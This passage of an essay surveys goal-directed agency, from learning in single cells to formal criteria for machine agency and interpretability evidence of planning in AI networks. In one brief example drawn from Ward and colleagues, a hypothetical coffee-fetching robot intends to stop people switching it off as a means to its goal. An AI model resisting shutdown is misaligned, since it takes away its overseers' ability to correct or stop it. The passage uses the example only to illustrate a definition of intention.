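Psychologists designed outcome devaluation for animals with brains. Most living things have no brain, and many are single cells, but they find food and get away from danger. Biologists were already arguing about whether such organisms act for goals when Thorndike was doing his experiments with cats.

### Loeb and Jennings

The physiologist Jacques Loeb thought that a simple organism's surroundings force it to move as it does. He called these movements tropisms, a word he took from the study of plants, some of which turn their leaves until light falls on them evenly. According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021), Loeb extended the idea to algae and animals. In his view, many of their movements are reactions to something that acts unevenly on the body, such as light, gravity or an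 electric current. An animal that swims towards a lamp need not want light or have learned anything about it.

The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings doubted that tropisms were enough to explain behaviour. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), he described experiments on *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped single cell that anchors itself underwater and filters food. Jennings used a pipette to squirt it with an irritant, which was carmine, a dye made from crushed insects, according to Popular Science's *These single-cell organisms don’t need brains to make up their minds*.

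The cell first bent away from the stream. If that didn't work, it used its cilia, the tiny beating hairs that sweep in food, to push water out of its mouth. If Jennings persisted, it contracted its whole body, and finally let go and floated away.

A tropism links one stimulus to one response, but here the same stimulus produced several responses in turn. Jennings took care to exclude fatigue and concluded that something inside the cell had changed. He thought the change was useful because the later responses were more effective. Jennings was looking for mechanisms, but Money (2026), in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*, quotes him as saying that if an amoeba were a large animal, people would credit it with hunger and desire on the same basis as a dog. That may be true, but people also credit moving triangles with desires.

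Researchers who tried to repeat Jennings's experiment in the 1960s used a different species of *Stentor*. All their cells swam away at the first squirt, and biologists dismissed his result. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena later used the same species as Jennings, filmed the cells and confirmed that they have a hierarchy of responses (*A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, 2019). They also found that the choice between contracting and detaching resembled a fair coin toss.

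The coin toss makes it harder to argue that the cell detaches because it has learned that contracting doesn't help. If each choice between contracting and detaching is an independent toss, half of the cells will detach the first time, a quarter will contract once and then detach, and an eighth will contract twice before detaching. A cell that has contracted five times without relief is then no more likely to detach than one that has never contracted.

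The order of the other responses requires some change inside the cell, but this could be simple. For example, a substance might build up while the irritant continues, triggering bending at a low level and the use of the cilia at a higher one. Such a cell would seem to be trying one remedy after another, although it would have no information about whether any had worked.

### Getting used to a tap

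The best-established form of learning in single cells is habituation, a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus. The single-celled *Stentor coeruleus* contracts when researchers tap its dish, but responds less and less as they continue. A contracted cell can't feed, so it benefits from ignoring harmless taps. It still contracts if the tap is harder, which suggests that it isn't just exhausted.

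Suppose each tap adds one unit of some substance to the cell, and half of the substance in the cell drains away before the next tap. Suppose also that the cell is less likely to contract when it holds more of the substance. It will hold 0.5 units just before the second tap, 0.75 before the third and 0.875 before the fourth, so it will be less likely to contract each time. When the taps stop, the substance will drain away and the response will return.

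This mechanism is too simple to explain habituation in *Stentor*. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* reports experiments on 1,200 cells. Each cell received 60 taps, rested for one to five hours, and then received 60 more. The cells largely recovered their tendency to contract during the rest, but they habituated faster the second time. If the first series had left only a substance that drains away, the second series should have matched the first once that substance was gone. The cell apparently also keeps a longer-lasting trace of the taps.

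Biologists are beginning to find out what this memory consists of. UCSF (2026), the university where some of the work took place, says that *Stentor* learns with molecular machinery like that of human neurons. But the machinery may work somewhat differently. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that block protein production made the cells habituate faster, the opposite of their effect in animals.

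Habituation doesn't require a goal, and it is also quite different from the learning used to explain the rat's behaviour. Sugar strengthens the rat's response to the lever, whereas repeated taps, with no reward, weaken a response that *Stentor* already had.

### Linking two events

Associative learning is closer to what happens to the rat, because the organism learns that one event goes with another. The evidence for it in single cells is much more disputed.

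In the early 1950s, the psychologist Beatrice Gelber tested *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. She repeatedly dipped a wire into a culture of these cells, coating it with bacteria on every third trial. After this training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before, and more than in an untrained group. Repeatedly dipping a clean wire did not have this effect.

Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, thought that the training had changed the water and not the cells. He found large numbers of bacteria near where the wire had been, so the *Paramecium* might just have gathered where there was food. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the water between trials, and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Katz and Deterline then repeated her result, but it disappeared when they stirred the culture vigorously before a final test.

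Gershman and colleagues suggest that this stirring was a form of contingency degradation. It spread the food around, so the wire no longer predicted where food would be. But one stir gives the cells little time to learn this, and Jensen's explanation predicts the same result more simply. Gelber's better evidence is that the cells did not approach the wire in the dark. If leftover bacteria were attracting them, it is hard to see why they would need light. Moving trained cells into fresh water before the test would settle the matter more directly.

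Critics also worry about sensitisation, in which a strong stimulus makes an organism respond more to everything. In 1979 Todd Hennessey and colleagues trained *Paramecium* to avoid a vibration by pairing it with an electric shock. They gave other cells the same vibrations and shocks at unrelated times, and these cells did not learn to avoid the vibration. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* objects that the experiment didn't exclude sensitisation. But sensitisation should have affected both groups, so the comparison is a fairly good answer.

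More recent experiments have used other species. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* describes pairing an electric field with a chemical that attracts amoebas. The pairing changed how they moved, and the change lasted 44 minutes on average. The researchers tracked more than 700 cells, according to *Cell Motility and Cancer*.

In 2026 Samuel Gershman and colleagues reported associative learning in *Stentor coeruleus*, in a preprint not yet peer-reviewed. In the experiment, as described in Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the cells received a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and the pair was repeated every 45 seconds. The cells at first became more likely to contract at the weak tap, then less likely as the trials continued. Weak taps alone produced no such rise, according to *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался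 способен к условным рефлексам*, a Russian news report from Rambler.

This comparison shows that the strong taps mattered, but sensitisation would also explain their effect. The researchers need to compare these cells with others that receive as many strong taps at unrelated times, as Hennessey's team did. The later fall is easier to explain, since the cells may have been habituating to both taps.

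Even if *Paramecium* did learn to associate the wire with food, this would not show that it approached the wire *in order to* eat. A pigeon that had learned that a signal meant food kept pecking at the signal even when pecking cancelled the food.

### The dispute about biological agency

Many biologists and philosophers think that an organism can be an agent without being able to learn or form intentions. In 2022, Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh defined an agent as a living system that can contribute to its own survival and functioning by regulating its structure and activities in response to the conditions it meets. *Stentor* easily fits this definition, since it bends, contracts or leaves depending on what is happening to it. Sultan says that agency in this sense requires neither conscious desire nor intention, and that researchers can test for it.

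For the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, agency requires acting for reasons of one's own. This sounds more demanding, but he thinks all living organisms do it. He and Henry Potter want to "naturalise" agency, or explain in ordinary scientific terms how an organism could have reasons. *Is Life Just Different?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, lists questions such a theory would have to answer, including how an organism sets its goals, whether anything inside it represents them, and how it combines information to decide what to do.

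James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne replied in 2025 that biological agency is "a concept without a research program". They argue that the word may only mean that an organism responds differently in different conditions, which biologists already call plasticity. If it means more than that, they think it refers to a mysterious power that explains nothing, like the "vital force" of the eighteenth century. Saying that *Stentor* let go because of its agency would not explain why it let go.

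Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, thinks this misunderstands the word "agency", which he takes to name something for biologists to explain, like photosynthesis. We still use the word "photosynthesis" even though chemists can describe how molecules absorb light and pass on electrons. Agency could likewise be real even though molecules and natural selection produce it. Ball agrees that some supporters of biological agency have claimed more than this, and that crediting every organism with desires would go beyond the evidence.

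This answers the charge of mystery well, but is weaker against the charge that agency is only plasticity under another name. Photosynthesis has much the same chemistry in an oak and a lettuce, but we don't yet know whether a hare escaping from a fox and a *Stentor* escaping from carmine have anything in common beyond adjusting to circumstances. Ball hopes that a theory of agency will explain how organisms set goals and resolve conflicts between them, but according to Quanta Magazine, nothing like it really exists yet. Potter suggests starting with ways to measure different dimensions of agency.

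The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes organisms that are agents from those that merely behave as if they were. He suspects that many claims about agency only redescribe plasticity. Requiring an agent to reflect consciously on its options is too strict a test to separate a rat from a cell, because the rat would fail it too, as would a person who runs for a bus without thinking.

### Natural selection as a third explanation

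DiFrisco and Gawne think that organisms are goal-directed, and they explain this by natural selection. An organism's "goals" are outcomes, such as finding a mate or fighting off an infection, that it pursues because ancestors that did so left more offspring.

This differs from both explanations of the rat because it doesn't refer to wants or beliefs, and it doesn't depend on anything that has happened to the organism itself. Skinner compared reinforcement with natural selection, but reinforcement changes an animal during its own life. Selection can produce an animal that does the right thing the first time it meets a situation.

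It also explains why organisms so often turn in a direction that is good for them, which Loeb's theory left out. A tropism explains only how light makes an organism turn.

Ball replies that natural selection "delivers" goal-directed behaviour without explaining it. We can't predict from hares having evolved to run from foxes whether a particular hare will turn left, hide or keep running, because that depends on the terrain, how tired the hare is and how close the fox is. He is right that selection leaves these details out, but he goes too far when he says that adaptation "predicts nothing". If selection produced a response, we should expect it to go wrong in circumstances the organism's ancestors never met. We should expect this less from an organism that can work out what its behaviour will do.

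DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that a goal explains an organism's behaviour only if we can detect the goal independently of what the behaviour achieves. Ball accepts this requirement but thinks we can meet it. A fox that fails to catch a hare was still trying to catch it, and researchers can study the circuits in its brain that control the chase.

He says the same about a phage pursuing a bacterium. If he means the virus that infects bacteria, this is a poor example, because phages can't propel themselves and mostly reach bacteria by drifting into them. A white blood cell would be a better example, because it crawls after bacteria.

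### A bacterium swims towards food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It can't steer, but it tends to reach places with more food because it tumbles less often when the concentration of certain chemicals is rising. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

Suppose a bacterium swims at 20 micrometres a second, and a run lasts 1.5 seconds if it is heading towards food and 1 second if it is heading away. A run towards the food covers 30 micrometres and a run away covers 20. If the bacterium sets off in each direction equally often, it gets 10 micrometres closer, on average, for every two runs.

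To swim toward a chemical, the bacterium needs to detect whether the concentration is rising. Proteins on its surface detect the chemical, and the cell keeps adjusting their sensitivity to match the level over the last few seconds. They therefore respond to changes in concentration, and a rise makes the cell less likely to tumble.

We could explain this by saying that the bacterium wants food and thinks there is more of it ahead, but these wants and beliefs add very little, because we already have one simple mechanism that covers all the cases. Bennett objected to the thoughtful chameleon for the same reason. The intentional explanation would still predict roughly where the bacterium will end up, which may be enough for someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance.

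Learned response explains bacterial chemotaxis less well. The bacterium has a memory of a sort, since what it does depends on the concentration a few seconds ago. But a newly divided cell already keeps swimming when the concentration rises, so reward did not teach it to. Bacteria may learn in other ways, and Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* describes evidence that they store memories across generations, but chemotaxis doesn't depend on such learning.

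Natural selection best explains why the mechanism exists. Bacteria that swam for longer when food was increasing grew and divided more. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use as food, and is not attracted to others that it uses readily. Natural selection also explains these mistakes, because a bacterium doesn't need to detect food as such if a few common chemicals are a good enough guide to it.

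The bacterium's mistakes don't prove that it has no goal. Rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but doesn't nourish them, and we don't usually conclude from this that they want nothing.

### What would show that a cell has a goal?

Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* offers a test for agency close to Taylor's analysis of purpose. Researchers can change either the circumstances or the goal and see whether the organism's behaviour adapts. An amoeba hunting *Paramecium* adjusts to its prey much as a cheetah does when a gazelle turns, only more slowly.

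*E. coli* passes the first part of this test, because it will end up somewhere else if we move the food. That is enough for Fulda, who doesn't think biological agency requires a mind. But a thermostat also adjusts to changes, and Fulda excludes it because its goal came from its designer. We can't see that difference by watching what it does. So we can use the test to identify goal-directed behaviour, but not to determine whether the organism has a goal in the sense that a rat may want sugar.

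To find that out, researchers would need a situation that natural selection couldn't have prepared the cell for. They could squirt carmine at one *Stentor* until it contracts, and at another until it bends. A third would receive the same squirts as the first, whatever it did. If, after many repetitions, the first cell contracted immediately, the second only bent, and the third had not changed in the same way as the first, this would be good evidence that the first two had learned which response stops the irritant.

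In 1940 J. W. French found that *Paramecium* got faster at leaving a tube by swimming downwards, as if it had learned that this was the way out. But in 1994 Hinkle and Wood found that *Stentor* in a tube swam downwards more often even when the exit was at the top. If the exit had been at the bottom, as usual, the cell would have seemed to be learning how to escape.

A cell that did learn which response works might still have only a stimulus-response association. Researchers could check with a devaluation test, in which they train a cell to make one movement for one food and a different movement for another, then make one of the foods harmful to it. If the cell made the movement for that food less often before getting either food again, it would have something that functions like a belief and a desire. The experiments with Gelber's wire and the amoebas' electric field can't provide this evidence,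 because they test whether a cell links two stimuli rather than a movement and its result.

A negative result would be hard to interpret. Gershman and colleagues point out that what one species of *Stentor* learns may be irrelevant to another. Rats had to taste the food while hungry before hunger changed how hard they worked for it, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a cell. The organisers of a workshop planned for November 2026 say it is unresolved whether tests developed for animals can simply be applied to microorganisms (McGivernLab, *Events*).

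## Criteria for calling a machine an agent

A thermostat turns a heater on when a room gets too cold and off when the room is warm enough. We know exactly how it works, which we can't say of *Stentor*, but that doesn't tell us whether it has a goal. We need a criterion to decide that, and researchers have proposed several since the 1940s. Some involve choosing between an intentional and a mechanical explanation of what the machine does, and others closely resemble the tests psychologists use on rats.

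### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. This work led to a short paper that, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, was central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines together.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. They admit that this is vague, so they add a mechanism, negative feedback. Signals from the goal show how far away the machine or animal still is, and it uses this error to correct what it does next. A torpedo that seeks its target works this way. A clock doesn't, because its movement isn't directed towards a final condition, even though someone designed it for a purpose.

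The torpedo turns because of its present error, so this kind of purpose doesn't require a cause in the future. Skinner's objection that a consequence can't explain the behaviour that precedes it therefore doesn't apply.

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought the same analysis applied to people. When patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, lift a glass of water to drink, their hand swings more and more widely as it nears their mouth. A machine with badly adjusted feedback overshoots its target in much the same way.

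A thermostat corrects the gap between the actual temperature and the one on its dial, so one objection is that it has a purpose too. Rosenblueth and colleagues could accept this and still rank it well below a cat, because they distinguish feedback that only follows a target from feedback that predicts where the target will be. A cat uses the second kind when it runs to cut off a mouse.

Feedback can show that a movement has a target, but not what the animal or machine is making the movement for. When a rat presses a lever, feedback guides its paw to the lever whether the rat is pressing out of habit or because it wants sugar. In both cases, the error that feedback corrects is the distance between paw and lever.

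### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn Dennett's choice between the intentional stance and a mechanical description into a calculation:

1. The observer lists some device hypotheses. Each is a rule that gives the probability of every possible output, given what has happened so far.
2. The observer also lists some agent hypotheses. Each assumes a goal, works out which actions would best achieve it, and predicts that the system will usually take one of them but will sometimes make mistakes.
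3. The observer works out how probable the system's actual behaviour was under each hypothesis, and takes a weighted average for each of the two families.
4. Each family starts with a probability of one half. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

probability of agent = agent likelihood ÷ (agent likelihood + device likelihood)

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner crosses a cluttered room to its charger. The path it takes has a probability of one in a million under the agent family and one in a hundred million under the device family. Both numbers are tiny because the robot could have taken so many paths, but only their ratio matters. The path is a hundred times as probable under the agent family, so if the two families were equally probable beforehand, the agent family's probability is now 100 ÷ 101, or about 99 per cent.

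Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with four coloured balloons. Their agents had the goal of reaching a balloon, while their devices chose each move using only the previous move and the contents of the next square. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the device family as under the agent family. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent family as under the device family.

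An agent doesn't have to be efficient. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the method still strongly favoured the agent family, because a simple device would have been very unlikely to get there at all. But the method can only select between the two families. It gave a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps a 92 per cent chance of being a device, although neither family predicted its path well.

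Whether something counts as an agent also depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. On one run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then switch to another. It was almost certainly an agent if the agent hypotheses allowed for changes of goal, but otherwise the device hypotheses explained the same path much better. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative. They think the thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "if it's cold, heat", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near the set temperature".

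The other extreme is the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that picks a move without searching ahead. It only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. So this method can strongly favour calling something an agent even if that thing has no representation of what its moves will lead to. A rat that presses out of habit could also count as an agent, since habit and desire predict the same presses for as long as the rat likes the sugar.

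### Would it act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. Suppose a rock is exactly the right size to block a pipe. It blocks the pipe as well as anything could, but it isn't trying to, and it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. In machine learning, a system's policy is the rule that maps its situation to its next action. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

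Their example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It can choose to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of ending up on the right is 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, the chances for choosing left and right swap, so left becomes the better choice. An agent would switch once it knew about the ice, while a clockwork mouse would keep choosing right.

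Changes like this can also reveal which outcome is the goal. The mouse responds to changes in the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. It would still want the cheese even if getting it led to nothing else, so the cheese is the goal and the position is only a means.

This closely resembles contingency degradation, but Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn about the change over many trials, and they look at what it does once its behaviour has settled. A rat that learned only by the error-correcting rule would also adapt eventually, because its old response would lose its stored value. It would therefore count as an agent even though it never represented the sugar. Outcome devaluation avoids this problem because the rat gets no new rewards during the test.

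*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the causal criterion but adds a condition that would exclude this rat. To have "functional agency", a system must also be able to represent how its actions are related to their outcomes. A response-outcome association does roughly this for an animal, and the added condition brings the criterion much closer to the psychologists' idea of goal-directed action.

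### The finished machine and the process that made it

For machines, a further question is where the adaptation has to happen. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat will carry on as before and make a cold room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

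They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which try out actions and receive a numerical reward that makes the successful ones more likely. Engineers usually fix the policy when training ends. If its actions later start to have different effects, the policy won't adapt unless someone trains it again. So the training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy usually doesn't.

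Kenton and colleagues want to know where goal-directed behaviour comes from, partly so that designers can avoid producing dangerous goals. For this purpose it makes sense to include the training, though calling a training process an agent may sound strange. By the same reasoning, *E. coli* together with natural selection would be an agent, since bacteria would have evolved to swim differently if food had been somewhere else. If we want to know why a finished robot has just turned left, however, its training is in the past, like the rewards that a rat has already received, and we need to know whether the robot itself would have turned right if turning left had led somewhere else.

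This doesn't require the robot's policy to change during its working life. A fixed program could take in a description of its surroundings, work out what each action would do and choose the best one. If a wall moved and the description changed with it, the same program would choose a different route. Whether its policy has adapted depends on whether "policy" means the whole program or the plan it has just made. To attribute wants and beliefs to the system, it seems enough that it responds correctly to information about what its actions will do, whether or not anyone has to retrain it.

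### What does a machine intend?

Even if a machine is an agent, it may not intend everything it causes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the intention with which an agent acts. In the simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would become at least as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

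Suppose sugar is worth 1 to a rat and the effort of pressing a lever subtracts 0.1. Pressing is then worth 0.9 and resting is worth 0. If the rat would get the sugar anyway, resting would be worth 1, which is better than pressing, so the rat presses with the intention of getting sugar. The lever also clicks, but if the click were guaranteed, resting would still be worth 0, which is worse than pressing, so the rat doesn't intend the click. The guaranteed sugar in this definition closely resembles the sugar given without a press in contingency degradation.

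A side effect can be serious and foreseen without being intended. Ward and colleagues imagine that Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

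The simple version fails when someone has several reasons. Suppose Alice gives money to charity at a cost of 10, and gets three benefits worth 6 each: she helps people, impresses her friends and pays less tax. Donating is worth 18 − 10 = 8. If she were guaranteed one benefit without donating, keeping her money would be worth only 6 and she would still donate, but with two guaranteed it would be worth 12 and she would keep it. The full definition therefore uses the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good. Here any two benefits form such a set, so Alice intends all three. The charity also signs her up for an unwanted newsletter, which she doesn't intend because it is in none of these sets.

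The definition also covers the means to an end. If a robot has to buy beans, work the espresso machine and stop people switching it off in order to fetch coffee, it intends each of these steps. Intention depends on how the agent represents the world, even when that representation is wrong or incomplete. Ward and colleagues use a well-known example in which Louis, driving to murder his uncle, loses control of his car out of nervousness and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know it was his uncle.

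We usually can't inspect what a machine values or how it represents the world, so Ward and colleagues also propose a test based on behaviour. An observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the machine then acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their original definition if the machine always finds the best policy, however its circumstances change, and switches policies only when it strictly gains by doing so.

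Real machines rarely meet these conditions, and Ward and colleagues admit that a very broad range of systems could count as having intentions under their test. For example, a thermostat turns the heater off if the sun warms the room. Its rule hasn't changed, but if a different output is enough to show intention, the thermostat was heating the room with the intention of making it warm. An observer may also change more than one thing at once. When Ward and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4, it translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user claimed to know the instructions already, perhaps because the claim revealed what they were for.

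The test for intention is very useful for finding out what an agent was trying to do. It can't replace a criterion for agency, though, because to use it we must already assume that the thing we are testing acts on its goals and its model of the world.

### Is reinforcement learning enough?

Computer scientists routinely call reinforcement-learning systems agents, but they don't usually use the term for systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples of correct outputs. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, agrees with this distinction. Both types of system meet the criteria for agency that he takes from Dretske, because both learn to produce certain outputs in response to certain inputs. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what the output makes possible later.

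A program that learns to label photographs doesn't have to account for how its label will affect the next photograph, but a chess program trained by reinforcement can learn to give up a piece because of the positions this leads to.

This is a real difference, but a system can have this sensitivity without wanting anything in the psychologists' sense. The simulated apes in Lind's model, for example, learn to take a tool for later use although they never represent the food. By Butlin's standard for minimal agency, learned responses could therefore explain what an agent does.

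In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) also argues that we may reasonably say that systems act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search forward through the consequences of their actions. Their model represents which actions lead to which results, and they choose an action because of facts that count in its favour, given their goals.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this is only another name for goal-directed control. He thinks acting for reasons, in the usual philosophical sense, may require much more. In his account, a system is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons *as* reasons and endorse or reject them. Its beliefs must be fairly separate from its desires, combine with one another and with different desires, and change in response to new evidence.

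Butlin and Dung could agree about everything a chess program does and still disagree about whether it has reasons. Their dispute resembles the one between Butterfill's Teleologist and Mentalist, and Butterfill's answer may work here too. If a person can run for the last bus for a reason without reflecting on that reason, we can't deny that a machine acts for reasons merely because it doesn't reflect on them. Dung seems to allow for this, since he says his conditions are enough for intentional agency but leaves open whether they are necessary.

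### Profiles instead of a verdict

Dung assesses agency on several dimensions rather than a single scale. Besides goal-directedness and acting for reasons, these include autonomy, planning and efficacy, which is how far a system can affect the world without help. An agent can rank high on one dimension and low on another. People with locked-in syndrome can move only their eyes, so they have very little efficacy, but they can plan and reflect as well as anyone. A character in a video game may act without waiting for a prompt, but its actions affect only a virtual world.

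Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a similar profile for use in regulating AI. They keep autonomy and efficacy, and add the complexity of a system's goals and the range of tasks it can do. They explicitly don't require humanlike mental states, so a robot that finds its way around a room can be an agent whether or not it has beliefs about the room. Their autonomy scale, adapted from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, starts with systems that can do only what someone dictates.

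This is a sensible way to decide how closely to supervise a machine. It isn't meant to determine whether the machine's behaviour has an intentional explanation. A highly autonomous robot could run entirely on learned responses.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), one of the most recent proposals, is stricter and requires an agent to have all of five elements: perception, intent, an assessment of what matters in the situation, limits on what it may do, and feedback. Ferreira thinks feedback explains how a machine keeps to a target but not how it decides which target to pursue, or whether to act at all. This is a good reason not to stop at the 1943 definition. But the paper reports no experiments, and Ferreira wrote the list with personal assistants in mind, so it is better evidence of what people want from such assistants than of what agency requires in general.

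### Responsibility and moral status

A machine can be an agent without being to blame for what it does. A cat, for example, is an agent by most of these criteria, but people don't hold cats morally responsible. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* treats it as a separate question whether an agent built on reinforcement learning can be genuinely responsible, meaning that it would be appropriate to praise, blame or punish it.

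Someone may have to be held responsible for the harm a machine does even if the machine can't be. Ferreira suggests that responsibility should go to the person or organisation on whose behalf the machine is authorised to act, or to its owner if there is none. This rule applies whether or not the machine has beliefs and desires. Its intentions could still matter, for example in deciding whether the harm was a means to its goal or a side effect. Ward and colleagues note that the law also recognises indirect intent, which covers side effects that were almost certain, such as the destruction of Alice's car. So a machine might have intended some harm in a legal sense even if it didn't in theirs.

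A thing has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Dung raises the possibility that agency contributes to moral status, but his account of intentional agency deliberately doesn't require consciousness. If moral status depends on being able to suffer, we could know that a machine plans, acts for reasons and reflects on them without knowing whether switching it off could wrong it.

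## What trained AI systems show

Researchers can read an artificial system's internal states, change them and rerun an identical copy, which they cannot do with a rat. This lets them check whether a system that learned only from reward, or from predicting text, has come to act on plans.

### "It was trained to"

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights are more or less random at first, and so is the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. A language model first learns from text by predicting the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the word that came next more probable. Developers then usually train it further with rewards. The final weights determine the system's policy.

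If someone asks why a robot turned left, "it was trained to" is a learned-response explanation, because it cites only past rewards. Those rewards may have strengthened a link between a stimulus and a movement, or a procedure for working out which movement to make, and the explanation would be the same in either case.

### Plans in a puzzle game

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such a procedure in a network that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

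The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, so nobody gave it a model of the game or a method of searching ahead. Other researchers had already found that this type of network does better if it has to stand still for a few steps before it starts. A large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce this effect, even though it looks like thinking.

Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple statistical tools for reading information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and another predicted the direction the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes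 given only the board.

Together, the predictions usually formed routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. Sometimes the network started with a route that would not work, perhaps because the player couldn't get behind the box to push it, and then replaced that route with a longer one. It also found a new route when the researchers added a wall partway through a level. When they made the player wait for five steps, the plans became more accurate.

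These plans might still not have affected the network's behaviour, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed without affecting it. To test this, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They altered the network's internal activity by adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

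The player now solved 90 to 99 per cent of 200 levels by the long route, depending on which of the network's three layers the researchers altered. With random patterns of similar strength, it did so in 28 to 34 per cent. In another 200 levels, the researchers tried to make the player push a box the long way round. They succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent, compared with 4 to 32 per cent using random patterns.

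This is strong evidence that the plans influence what the network does. The evidence that the network evaluates them is weaker, because it consists largely of examples in which a better plan replaced a bad one. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they don't know how generally such planning develops.

Psychologists call an animal "model-free" if it chooses by stored values. Bush's network learned without a model, but it seems to choose its moves by working out where they will lead. So a system shaped by reward doesn't necessarily act only on learned responses. In Dretske's terms, training is the structuring cause that gave the plans control over the player's moves, and a particular plan also helps to explain why the player has just gone round a wall.

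It is less clear that the network wants the boxes on the targets. The added wall works rather like a test for belief, because it changes what a route will achieve and the network adjusts without further training. Bush and colleagues didn't run the corresponding test for desire, which would remove the value of putting a box on a target. The network may have no representation of that value that could change.

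The network also planned routes after the researchers had removed the player from a level, even though no plan could then achieve anything. Planning may itself be a response that boxes and targets trigger, as when someone wakes on a day off and starts working out which train to catch.

### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model, which writes one word at a time, thinks ahead. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their company, Anthropic, released in 2024. When they gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

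To see how the model did this, the researchers built a more readable approximation of the network from "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit".

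Researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. In a poem about boxes of books, for example, the model wrote that the pages began to hop like a rabbit.

A bare stimulus-response link can't easily explain how the model's choice of words in the middle of the line depended on a word it hadn't written yet. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed planned words in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

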